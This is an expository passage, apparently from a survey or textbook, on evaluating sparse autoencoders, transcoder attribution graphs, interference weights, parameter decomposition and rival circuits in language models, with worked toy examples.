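The causal editing test swaps some of the latent values for one entity, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for Paris's language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

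Korznikov and colleagues report label-quality scores of 0.87 for their controls and 0.90 for trained dictionaries, and conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is true of the directions, but the controls were still partly trained. A label score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with frozen directions still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn to respond to real properties of the text. Freezing the encoder is the better control for labels, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A good label is therefore some evidence that training has found a real pattern in when the latent is active, but almost no evidence that the latent's direction is right.

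The near-tie in causal editing should also be interpreted with caution, because it comes from the nearly frozen directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. With fully frozen directions, the editing score fell to 0.55. At the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, every dictionary scored close to 0.5, so the test barely distinguished them. Overall, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons for causal editing and 21 of 30 for probing with one latent.

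*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* separated learned directions from random ones more clearly by testing them on a specific task, using the sentences about Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues first built a reference dictionary by averaging GPT-2 small's activations over all prompts with a given name or word order. More than 80% of the time, replacing one entry of this dictionary with another, for example to change the name that the model should give, had the same effect as inserting the activation from a real prompt.

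They then tried the same edits with SAEs, changing two, four or six latents. SAEs trained on these sentences had some success, though less than the reference dictionary. Versions with frozen random directions did much worse, so learning the directions did matter for control on this task. However, the frozen versions did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more changes to have a detectable effect. Since most public dictionaries are trained on general text, an evaluator can't assume they would beat a random control on a particular task.

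### Noise in the scores

An evaluator needs to know how much a score varies by chance before drawing strong conclusions from a difference between two dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and ran each test five times on the same Gemma dictionary, changing only the test's random seed.

For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise if each score came from one run. For automated labels, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real but small. Targeted probe perturbation was much less precise, with a standard deviation of 16 to 39% of the average score at its noisier settings.

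Some tests can also score worse dictionaries higher. Targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal, both delete latents and measure the damage to probes. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary for the synthetic benchmark, with the true directions and exact values of 4,096 features. Shi and colleagues report that spurious correlation removal at its usual setting ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

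On the same synthetic data, probing accuracy could hardly separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. It was above 0.99 for dictionaries whose average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in only one or two settings, which makes noise a bigger problem. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On many of the other measures, a different version scored best for each random start.

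### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent can point in the right direction for a feature and still fail to detect it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a small network to compress 32 synthetic features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well. Bal fitted dictionaries of 128 latents to the network's activations and counted a feature as matched if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then intervened on each matched latent and measured the effect on the network's output.

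In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 features had a matched latent that was never active when the feature was present. In a badly trained one, 17 of the 22 did. Deleting such a latent does nothing on inputs where the feature is present, because the latent is already at zero.

The layer h = f1 − f2 shows one way this can happen. Suppose a dictionary has a latent that computes ReLU(h), with direction +1. Feature 2 has direction −1, so if we ignore the sign, the latent matches both features perfectly. But when only feature 2 is active, h is −1 and the latent is 0, so a monitor built on this latent would never detect feature 2. Pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction would still produce feature 2, so the latent would appear to work if we tested it only by steering.

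Bal found five pairs of opposite features in which steering through a latent worked but deleting it had no effect. Taking the sign into account would rule out these false matches. In the badly trained dictionary, the matched latent also stayed at zero because other latents filled the few active places available. Only checking when the latent is active would reveal this.

Bal also tested a published GPT-2 small dictionary on 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents never responded to its concept. With so few matches, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that being the closest match means little unless the match is also good.

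### Small components with large effects

The tests described so far start from a dictionary's latents. Another approach is to look for the part of an activation that changes behaviour and measure how much of the variance in activations it accounts for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

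Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. It describes how a small change in the activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 texts. The name comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities used to calculate the vectors. The J-space consists of all the activations that can be formed by adding together a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights.

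To get a vector for each concept, the researchers recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 J-lens vectors that came closest to each concept vector. This combination, the J-space component, typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

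The swap test measures how changing a component of the model's activations affects its answer. A prompt told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was about to answer "Soccer", the test removed the soccer component from its activations and added an equal amount of the rugby component. A swap succeeded if the new item, which had started outside the model's ten most likely answers, reached the top five.

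| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

Even the 5% success rate for remainders seems to depend on the J-space, possibly because the remainder causes later layers to recompute the concept and write it there. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens readings at their original values, the success rate fell to zero.

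This is good evidence that the model uses the J-space component when it names a concept. But the rates don't show how much each part contributes in normal operation, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6 to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so rescaling made it nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder. The task also favours the J-lens vectors, since they come from effects on output words, which the test counts. The remainder may matter more for other behaviour. The model could still write fluently with the J-space suppressed, but it had trouble with complex reasoning.

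The finding matters for dictionaries because the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. A dictionary that leaves 25% of the variance unexplained could in principle miss the whole component. Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test whether existing dictionaries miss it. They also describe the opposite problem, which Braun and colleagues found in 2024. One dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for the same direction.

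Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a reconstruction can replace the real activation. Evaluators have to run the model on the reconstructions and check the specific behaviour they care about.

### A verdict on one latent

Suppose an auditor is studying the model that uses simpler words for children and finds a latent labelled "the reader is a child". The auditor runs these tests on new prompts. The results are invented for this example.

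| Test | Latent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.91 | 0.87 for a dictionary with frozen directions |
| Detecting child readers (F1) | 0.74 | 0.96 for a linear probe |
| Pushing along the direction simplifies answers to adults | 70% of questions | 6% for random directions of the same length |
| Removing the component makes answers to children harder | 15% of questions | 65% for the average difference between children's and adults' activations |

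The probe shows that the layer represents the feature and that a linear decoder can read it. The label score adds little, because a dictionary with random directions scores almost as high.

The latent's F1 score comes from a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60, so 95% of the prompts that activate it are from children, but it stays inactive on 40% of children's prompts. The auditor reads the missed prompts and finds that most are about animals. A separate latent for children asking about animals has probably absorbed these cases. That would also explain why removing the first latent has so little effect on answers to children.

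The steering result supports the claim that the model uses something along this direction. It doesn't show that this is the feature's own direction, since the mixed latent along (2, 1) could pass the same test. The auditor also hasn't tested whether the dictionary's reconstruction can substitute for the layer, or which later parts of the model respond to steering.

The auditor can report that the model has a readable feature for child readers and that this latent is a partial detector for it. The latent would help find examples and steer the model towards simpler language. It would be a poor safeguard, because a filter that relied on it would miss two in five children.

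## Tracing circuits through overlapping features

Even if a latent passes every test in isolation, we may not know what produces it or what it affects. In the child-reader example, steering made the answers simpler, but the auditor didn't know which later parts of the model it affected. A circuit is a hypothesis about these causes and effects. When its parts are latents, both the parts and the connections between them are estimates.

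### A replacement for the MLP layers

SAE latents are hard to use as the units of a circuit. If a latent in layer 5 affects one in layer 8, some of the effect passes through the nonlinear steps of the MLP layers in between, so the same change in the first latent can have a large effect on the second in one prompt and none in another.

A transcoder replaces a nonlinear MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from its input. Each of the transcoder's latents reads from the residual stream along one fixed vector and writes to it along another. The direct connection between two latents is then a single virtual weight, the inner product of the earlier latent's write vector and the later latent's read vector.

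Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If z(i) lists the latent values at layer i, the predicted output of MLP layer j is

ŷ(j) = D(1→j)·z(1) + D(2→j)·z(2) + ... + D(j→j)·z(j),

where each D is a matrix of learned directions. Training reduces the prediction error at all layers together, with a penalty that keeps most latents inactive. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer language model, and with up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

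A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure. Even on these harder prompts, 50% agreement makes the replacement a poor stand-in for the original.

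To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which borrows from the original's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, so the input to each latent is exactly a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

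contribution of s to t = (value of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, including those through the fixed attention patterns. If a latent for Texas has the value 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2 to that latent. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the added-back differences, called error nodes.

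### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

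The simplified graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" promote a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas latents and that group both promote latents for saying "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from the Dallas latents to the "Austin" latents.

Getting from the raw graph to this picture takes a lot of judgement. About a hundred or more latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by scoring each node's influence on the output through all paths and keeping the most influential. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, pruning had these effects:

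| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning works well if a few strong connections account for most of the effect on a latent, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The forum post *Sparsely Connected Cross Layer Transcoders* observes that a latent typically depends slightly on each of many earlier ones, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect. Suppose a latent gets 1 unit of input from one strong connection and 0.01 from each of 200 weak ones. The weak ones supply two-thirds of the total, but a diagram that keeps only strong connections would show the single strong one as the only source.

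The researchers then sort the remaining latents by hand into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three together. They also tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all their cases.

Feature splitting makes some grouping of latents unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no general "say *during*" latent that was active on all twelve. Groups can contain latents that fit the group's label poorly. For example, a group for Michael Jordan in a prompt about basketball includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

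### Testing the Dallas graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They settled on the labels and groups before the tests, then set each group's activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the group for the word "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left the Texas group mostly unchanged.

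They also ran a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

The swap is good evidence that the model can use the state to choose the city, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself give a reason to expect Sacramento. But the swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the two-step route. The model could rely mainly on the memorised link and still respond to a strong intervention on the two-step route.

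Some of the other agreement is less informative than it looks. The transcoder's latents write to many layers, so a test has to specify the last layer the push applies to. Before that layer, the procedure holds the MLP outputs at their altered values and prevents knock-on effects. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the effects on latents in those layers must then match the direct arrows in the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful test easier to find.

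Their broader checks gave more modest results. Across pairs of latents, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later latent of removing the earlier one. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. A single arrow between nearby layers is therefore easier to trust than a long chain of arrows.

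### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and outputs on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes supply whatever the latents miss. This match isn't evidence for the graph, since even a transcoder with no latents would produce it. Suppose the original MLP layers push the model towards "Austin" by 5 units. If the latents supply 3 of those units, the error nodes supply the other 2, and if the latents supply only 0.1, the error nodes supply 4.9.

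Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so any explanation stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how often this happens. Completeness is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from latents or tokens, as opposed to error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only the influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node. On a prompt they chose as representative, with 10 million latents in each case, the scores were:

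| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer (a separate transcoder for each layer) | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain each step about equally well, but their replacement scores differ widely. Path length probably accounts for most of the difference. If every node gets 80% of its input from latents and tokens, a path with two links avoids the error nodes 0.8² = 64% of the time, and one with four links 41% of the time. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 links in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one.

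Circuits built from SAE latents also rely on error nodes. In one earlier method, removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance on the task the circuit was meant to explain. Anyone who reports that such a circuit reproduces a behaviour should therefore also report how it performs without the error nodes.

Error nodes sometimes obscure nearly all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. A safety auditor would especially want to understand prompts like this one, but the transcoder probably fails on them because they are so unusual.

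### Paths that are too short

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, which make graphs easier to read but may not match the model's actual computation. Suppose layer 1 computes B from A, and layer 2 then computes C from B. A cross-layer latent for A can write B into the output of layer 1 and C into the output of layer 2. This uses one active latent, whereas a faithful account needs two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The outputs are identical on ordinary text and differ only if someone removes B between the layers, because C then disappears in the original model but stays in the replacement.

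The forum post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model that computes logical functions through a known circuit. It also presents preliminary evidence from language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a likely case from their own work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-link chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapses into latents at layer 1. The chain may just repeat the same information, in which case the shorter graph is a fair summary. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

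The arrow from Dallas straight to "Austin" raises the same problem. The model may really take this shortcut, or the transcoder may have flattened a two-step computation. A per-layer graph of the same prompt would help distinguish these possibilities, though its longer paths would run into more error nodes. Researchers outside Anthropic can make such comparisons on open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools and results, describes a public library that draws attribution graphs for models such as Gemma 2 2B and supports both types of transcoder.

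### What the fixed attention patterns leave out

Attention layers determine which earlier tokens to draw on and then copy information from them. An attribution graph includes the copying, but the choice of tokens is fixed to what it was in the original model. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this.

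Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. In one example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate separately to find three latents that seem to mark correct options. Their interventions showed that these latents affect the answer. Later work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between pairs of latents and includes the results in the graph.

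The graphs also leave out inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when a question is about someone famous. The model answers such questions partly because these latents are off, so the graphs miss part of the explanation. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed these latents.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph is therefore fair evidence about one prompt, but its clarity is a poor guide to what the method would show on a new one, particularly one an auditor did not choose for its simplicity.

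### Real and accidental connections

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Finding out how latents interact in general would ideally mean reading the virtual weights directly, but overlapping directions make these hard to interpret, because the weight between two features also depends on every other feature that shares the space.

Suppose three features write to a two-dimensional residual stream:

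- "the reader is a child", along (1, 0)
- "the text is about animals", along (0.6, 0.8)
- "the text is about tax law", along (0.6, −0.8)

A later feature, "use simple words", reads the stream along some vector (a, b). Suppose the network would do best with a weight of 1 from the child feature, 0 from animals and −0.5 from tax law. The actual weights are a, 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.6a − 0.8b. The last two always add up to 1.2 times the first, so no choice of a and b gives the ideal weights. If the three features are equally common, occur one at a time and have the value 1, the squared error is smallest at a = 0.41 and b = 0.31.

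| Connection to "use simple words" | Ideal weight | Best available weight |
|---|---|---|
| Child reader | 1 | 0.41 |
| Animals | 0 | 0.49 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.01 |

The largest weight belongs to a connection that makes the network perform worse, while the weight of the real connection from tax law has shrunk almost to zero. A threshold of 0.45 would keep only the false connection. A threshold of 0.1 would also keep the true connection from the child feature, but would still miss the one from tax law. All three feature directions are exactly right, and the error comes from fitting the connections into too few dimensions.

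Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the accidental part an interference weight. They consider two ways to define it. One compares each weight with its ideal value, as in the table. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the loss worse. The second doesn't require knowing the ideal network, but it does require a separate test for each ordered pair of latents, which is about 100 trillion tests for 10 million latents.

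In the simplest toy network, which only had to reproduce its inputs, the real weights could mostly be distinguished from the accidental ones by size. In networks trained to approximate a more complicated set of connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models. Repeating the training from another random start helped to separate them in the simpler case, because the real weights came out similar and the accidental ones varied. This check is useful for small networks, but few people can afford to retrain a large language model to do it.

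The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to whether it helps in Anthropic's one-layer transformer, where "IN" had a large but harmful connection to "utions". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The largest weights of a latent that responds to Chinese text were useful and pointed to parts of Chinese characters, but those of a latent that responds to the endings of French and other European words pointed to Arabic script.

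Ranking the weights by their estimated effect on the output worked better. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (natural-log units). Removing 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, damaged the model severely. So filtering removes many accidental connections, but the remaining weights are still far too dense to read like a diagram.

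### Using connections to predict steering

Larger models need a cheaper filter. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight from latent i to latent j by

E[zi·zj] / E[zj],

where E is an average over many texts. This measures how active the first latent tends to be when the second one is active. If two latents never occur together, their connection scores 0 however large the weight is. The filter also has a predictable weakness with suppression. If tax law really does switch off "use simple words", the two will rarely be active together, and the filter will discount a connection that is working as it should. The ranking can also promote tiny weights between latents that often occur together.

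Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether these filtered connections can predict what a latent does. Two latents active on the question "What is the color of grass?" looked almost the same. Both responded to passages about the colour green and directly promoted words for it. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second latent's connections led mainly to latents for the colour codes used in web pages. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

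The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

(rank of the right latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1),

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
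|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but the improvement is small. In a group of five, a score of 0.381 means the right latent ranked about 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The test was also very small, with only ten groups. If the groups had four latents each and Opus ranked each group by a fixed but arbitrary preference, it would score 0.381 or better roughly one time in six. The green example is a better reason to look at connections, because they led to a new prompt on which the latent behaved as predicted.

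The first row may matter more to anyone reading published labels. Labels are usually based on the texts that activate a latent, and here, using those texts to pick out the latent that affected the answer worked barely better than chance. The groups were meant to be hard, with members that looked alike, but large dictionaries contain many such similar latents. An investigator who finds a plausible latent in a graph will therefore often have to rule out several others.

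### Splitting the weights instead

All these methods start by estimating features from activations and then work out the connections. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights that carry out the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

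W = u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + ... + remainder.

Each piece reads its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that share dimensions.

Many different sums give the same matrix, so the training objective must determine which one to use. For each token, a second network estimates how necessary each piece is, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that few pieces count as necessary on any one token. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unnecessary pieces are wholly or partly switched off, in any combination.

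The last three words rule out several kinds of false explanation. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would accept that both are unnecessary. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so the stricter rule counts both as necessary. The stricter rule also penalises a method that splits one piece into 24 narrow versions and marks only one of them as necessary at a time, because switching some of the others back on would add the same output several times over.

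Nobody can test every combination of amounts by which to switch off the unnecessary pieces, so training uses two kinds of sample. Random samples switch off each unnecessary piece by a random amount. For adversarial samples, an optimiser searches for the combination of amounts that changes the model's output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with four different limits on the number of pieces, the largest eight times the smallest. Each run ended up with about 6,500 to 7,000 live pieces, meaning those active at least once in a million tokens. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The choice of size therefore matters much less with this method. As with dictionaries, agreement between runs doesn't establish that the model itself uses these pieces. The researchers also noticed that some pieces seemed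 to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed forwards or backwards along v.

The method also applies to attention layers, where attribution graphs are weakest. In layer 1, two pieces that were active on nearly every token made the model attend to recent tokens. Their weights were spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so a study that treated each head as a unit would have found only part of this mechanism in any one head. Removing one of the two pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect.

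The decomposition is still a rough replacement for the model. Processing an average token takes about 205 pieces across the whole network. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The figure for the largest GPT-4 dictionary was similar, at 10%, but that dictionary replaced only one layer of a much larger model, and such comparisons between models are loose.

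The adversarial test is harder for the method. The adversary may tamper only with pieces that the method has marked as unnecessary, so this would hardly affect a perfect decomposition. The test measures the effect as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 if they are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
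| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the altered model could still write text that wasn't entirely nonsense. By 160 steps, its predictions barely resembled the original's, so not every combination of the unnecessary pieces can be switched off without greatly changing the predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, and superposition suggests one reason. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Most of these effects cancel, so their total is typically about 1 in size. An adversary who switches off only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. Each piece can be negligible on its own, as labelled, even though the model depends on thousands of them cancelling out. The failure may therefore come from how the network stores its computations as well as from mistakes in the decomposition,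 and the adversarial scores alone can't separate the two.

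## Testing whether another circuit fits as well

Interventions like those on the Dallas graph test one proposed circuit. They don't show whether a different set of parts would pass the same tests. If one would, we can't tell from the tests which set the network uses.

### Three tests and a redundant network

Researchers usually judge a circuit by three properties:

- *Faithfulness.* The network behaves as before when only the circuit works normally and the researchers have removed everything else.
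- *Completeness.* The circuit leaves out nothing that could do the job by itself. The usual check is to remove the circuit, keep everything else and see whether the behaviour disappears. Some papers call this necessity.
- *Minimality.* The circuit has no parts it could do without. In practice, many papers just report the share of the network's connections that it contains.

"Removing" a part can mean setting its activity to zero (zero ablation), to its average (mean ablation) or to its value on another input (resampling).

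Suppose three paths run from the feature "the reader is a child" to a model's choice of words. On a child's question, paths A and B each add 1 to a score and path C subtracts 1. On an adult's question, all three add 0. The model uses simple words if the score is above 0.5.

| Paths kept | Score on a child's question | Simple words? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 1 | Yes |
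| B and C | 0 | No |
| A and C | 0 | No |

Path A passes all three tests because on its own it gives exactly the same score as the full model, the behaviour disappears without it, and a single path can't get any smaller. Path B also passes all three, though it has nothing in common with path A. The completeness test doesn't reveal path B as an alternative because C cancels B whenever A is removed.

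Bushnaq and colleagues used a stricter rule, switching off the parts outside the circuit in any combination. This would reveal the problem, because removing B alone brings the score to 0. Most circuit studies test only one combination, removing everything outside the circuit at once.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can try every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for tiny networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

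A made-up XOR network shows what such a search involves. It has four hidden units, each of which outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- p: the first input is true and the second is false
- q: the second is true and the first is false
- r: at least one is true
- s: both are true

The network outputs yes if p + q + r − s is above 0.5. The four units form 15 non-empty sets, and six of these still give the right answer on all four possible inputs when the other units are set to zero. The two smallest, {p, q} and {r, s}, share no units and follow different algorithms. {p, q} checks for each of the two ways exactly one input can be true, while {r, s} checks that at least one input is true but not both.

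In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. They also found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to every unit. One reason there are so many is that the options for different units multiply, and a unit can have several options because its outputs aren't limited to 0 and 1. For example, if a unit outputs 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is and 2 when both are, it computes "or" if we count any output above 0.5 as true, and "and" if we count only outputs above 1.5.

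They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for a place in the network that implements it. A match had to be causal, meaning that changing the part of the activations that represents one of the algorithm's variables had to change the output as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms met this criterion in the same network, and a single algorithm could match several subspaces of the activations. All four steps (picking a circuit, interpreting it, picking an algorithm and locating it) therefore had more than one valid answer. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with the size of the network.

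A circuit can easily match these networks because it only has to get four answers right. A language task has far more cases, which should rule out many competing circuits, but a language model also has far more candidate circuits. Even GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, which form about 10^9,800 possible subsets.

### Two circuits for Mary and John

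Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They used the sentences about Mary and John, in which the model should name the person mentioned only once. After an optimiser had found one accurate circuit, they ran the optimiser again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. They set all connections outside the circuit being tested to zero.

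| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so both circuits pass the tests for faithfulness and completeness. The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks and task variants, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11%.

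Counting shared connections understates how much the circuits have in common. The circuits from 20 runs of the search shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone were enough to get more than 90% of the sentences right. So every run found the same small core, along with hundreds of connections that varied from run to run.

Chen and colleagues reduced the core to three connections, which still reached 86.7% accuracy. When they removed these three from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit above 80%. Still, they say the core isn't essential. When they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits without the core for each order. In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

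The three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from the head to the output. The circuit keeps the inputs that determine what the head copies but not those that determine which tokens it attends to, so the head attends to every token equally. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, found that this head normally lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The circuit may therefore just give a lower score to whichever name appears twice. This would usually produce the right answer, but the full model may find it in a different way.

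Some of the variety also comes from setting too weak a requirement for circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to rank the right name above the wrong one with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% under the first requirement and by 34% under the second. The stricter requirement produced larger circuits, and more than one circuit still met it.

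### Circuits from resampled prompts

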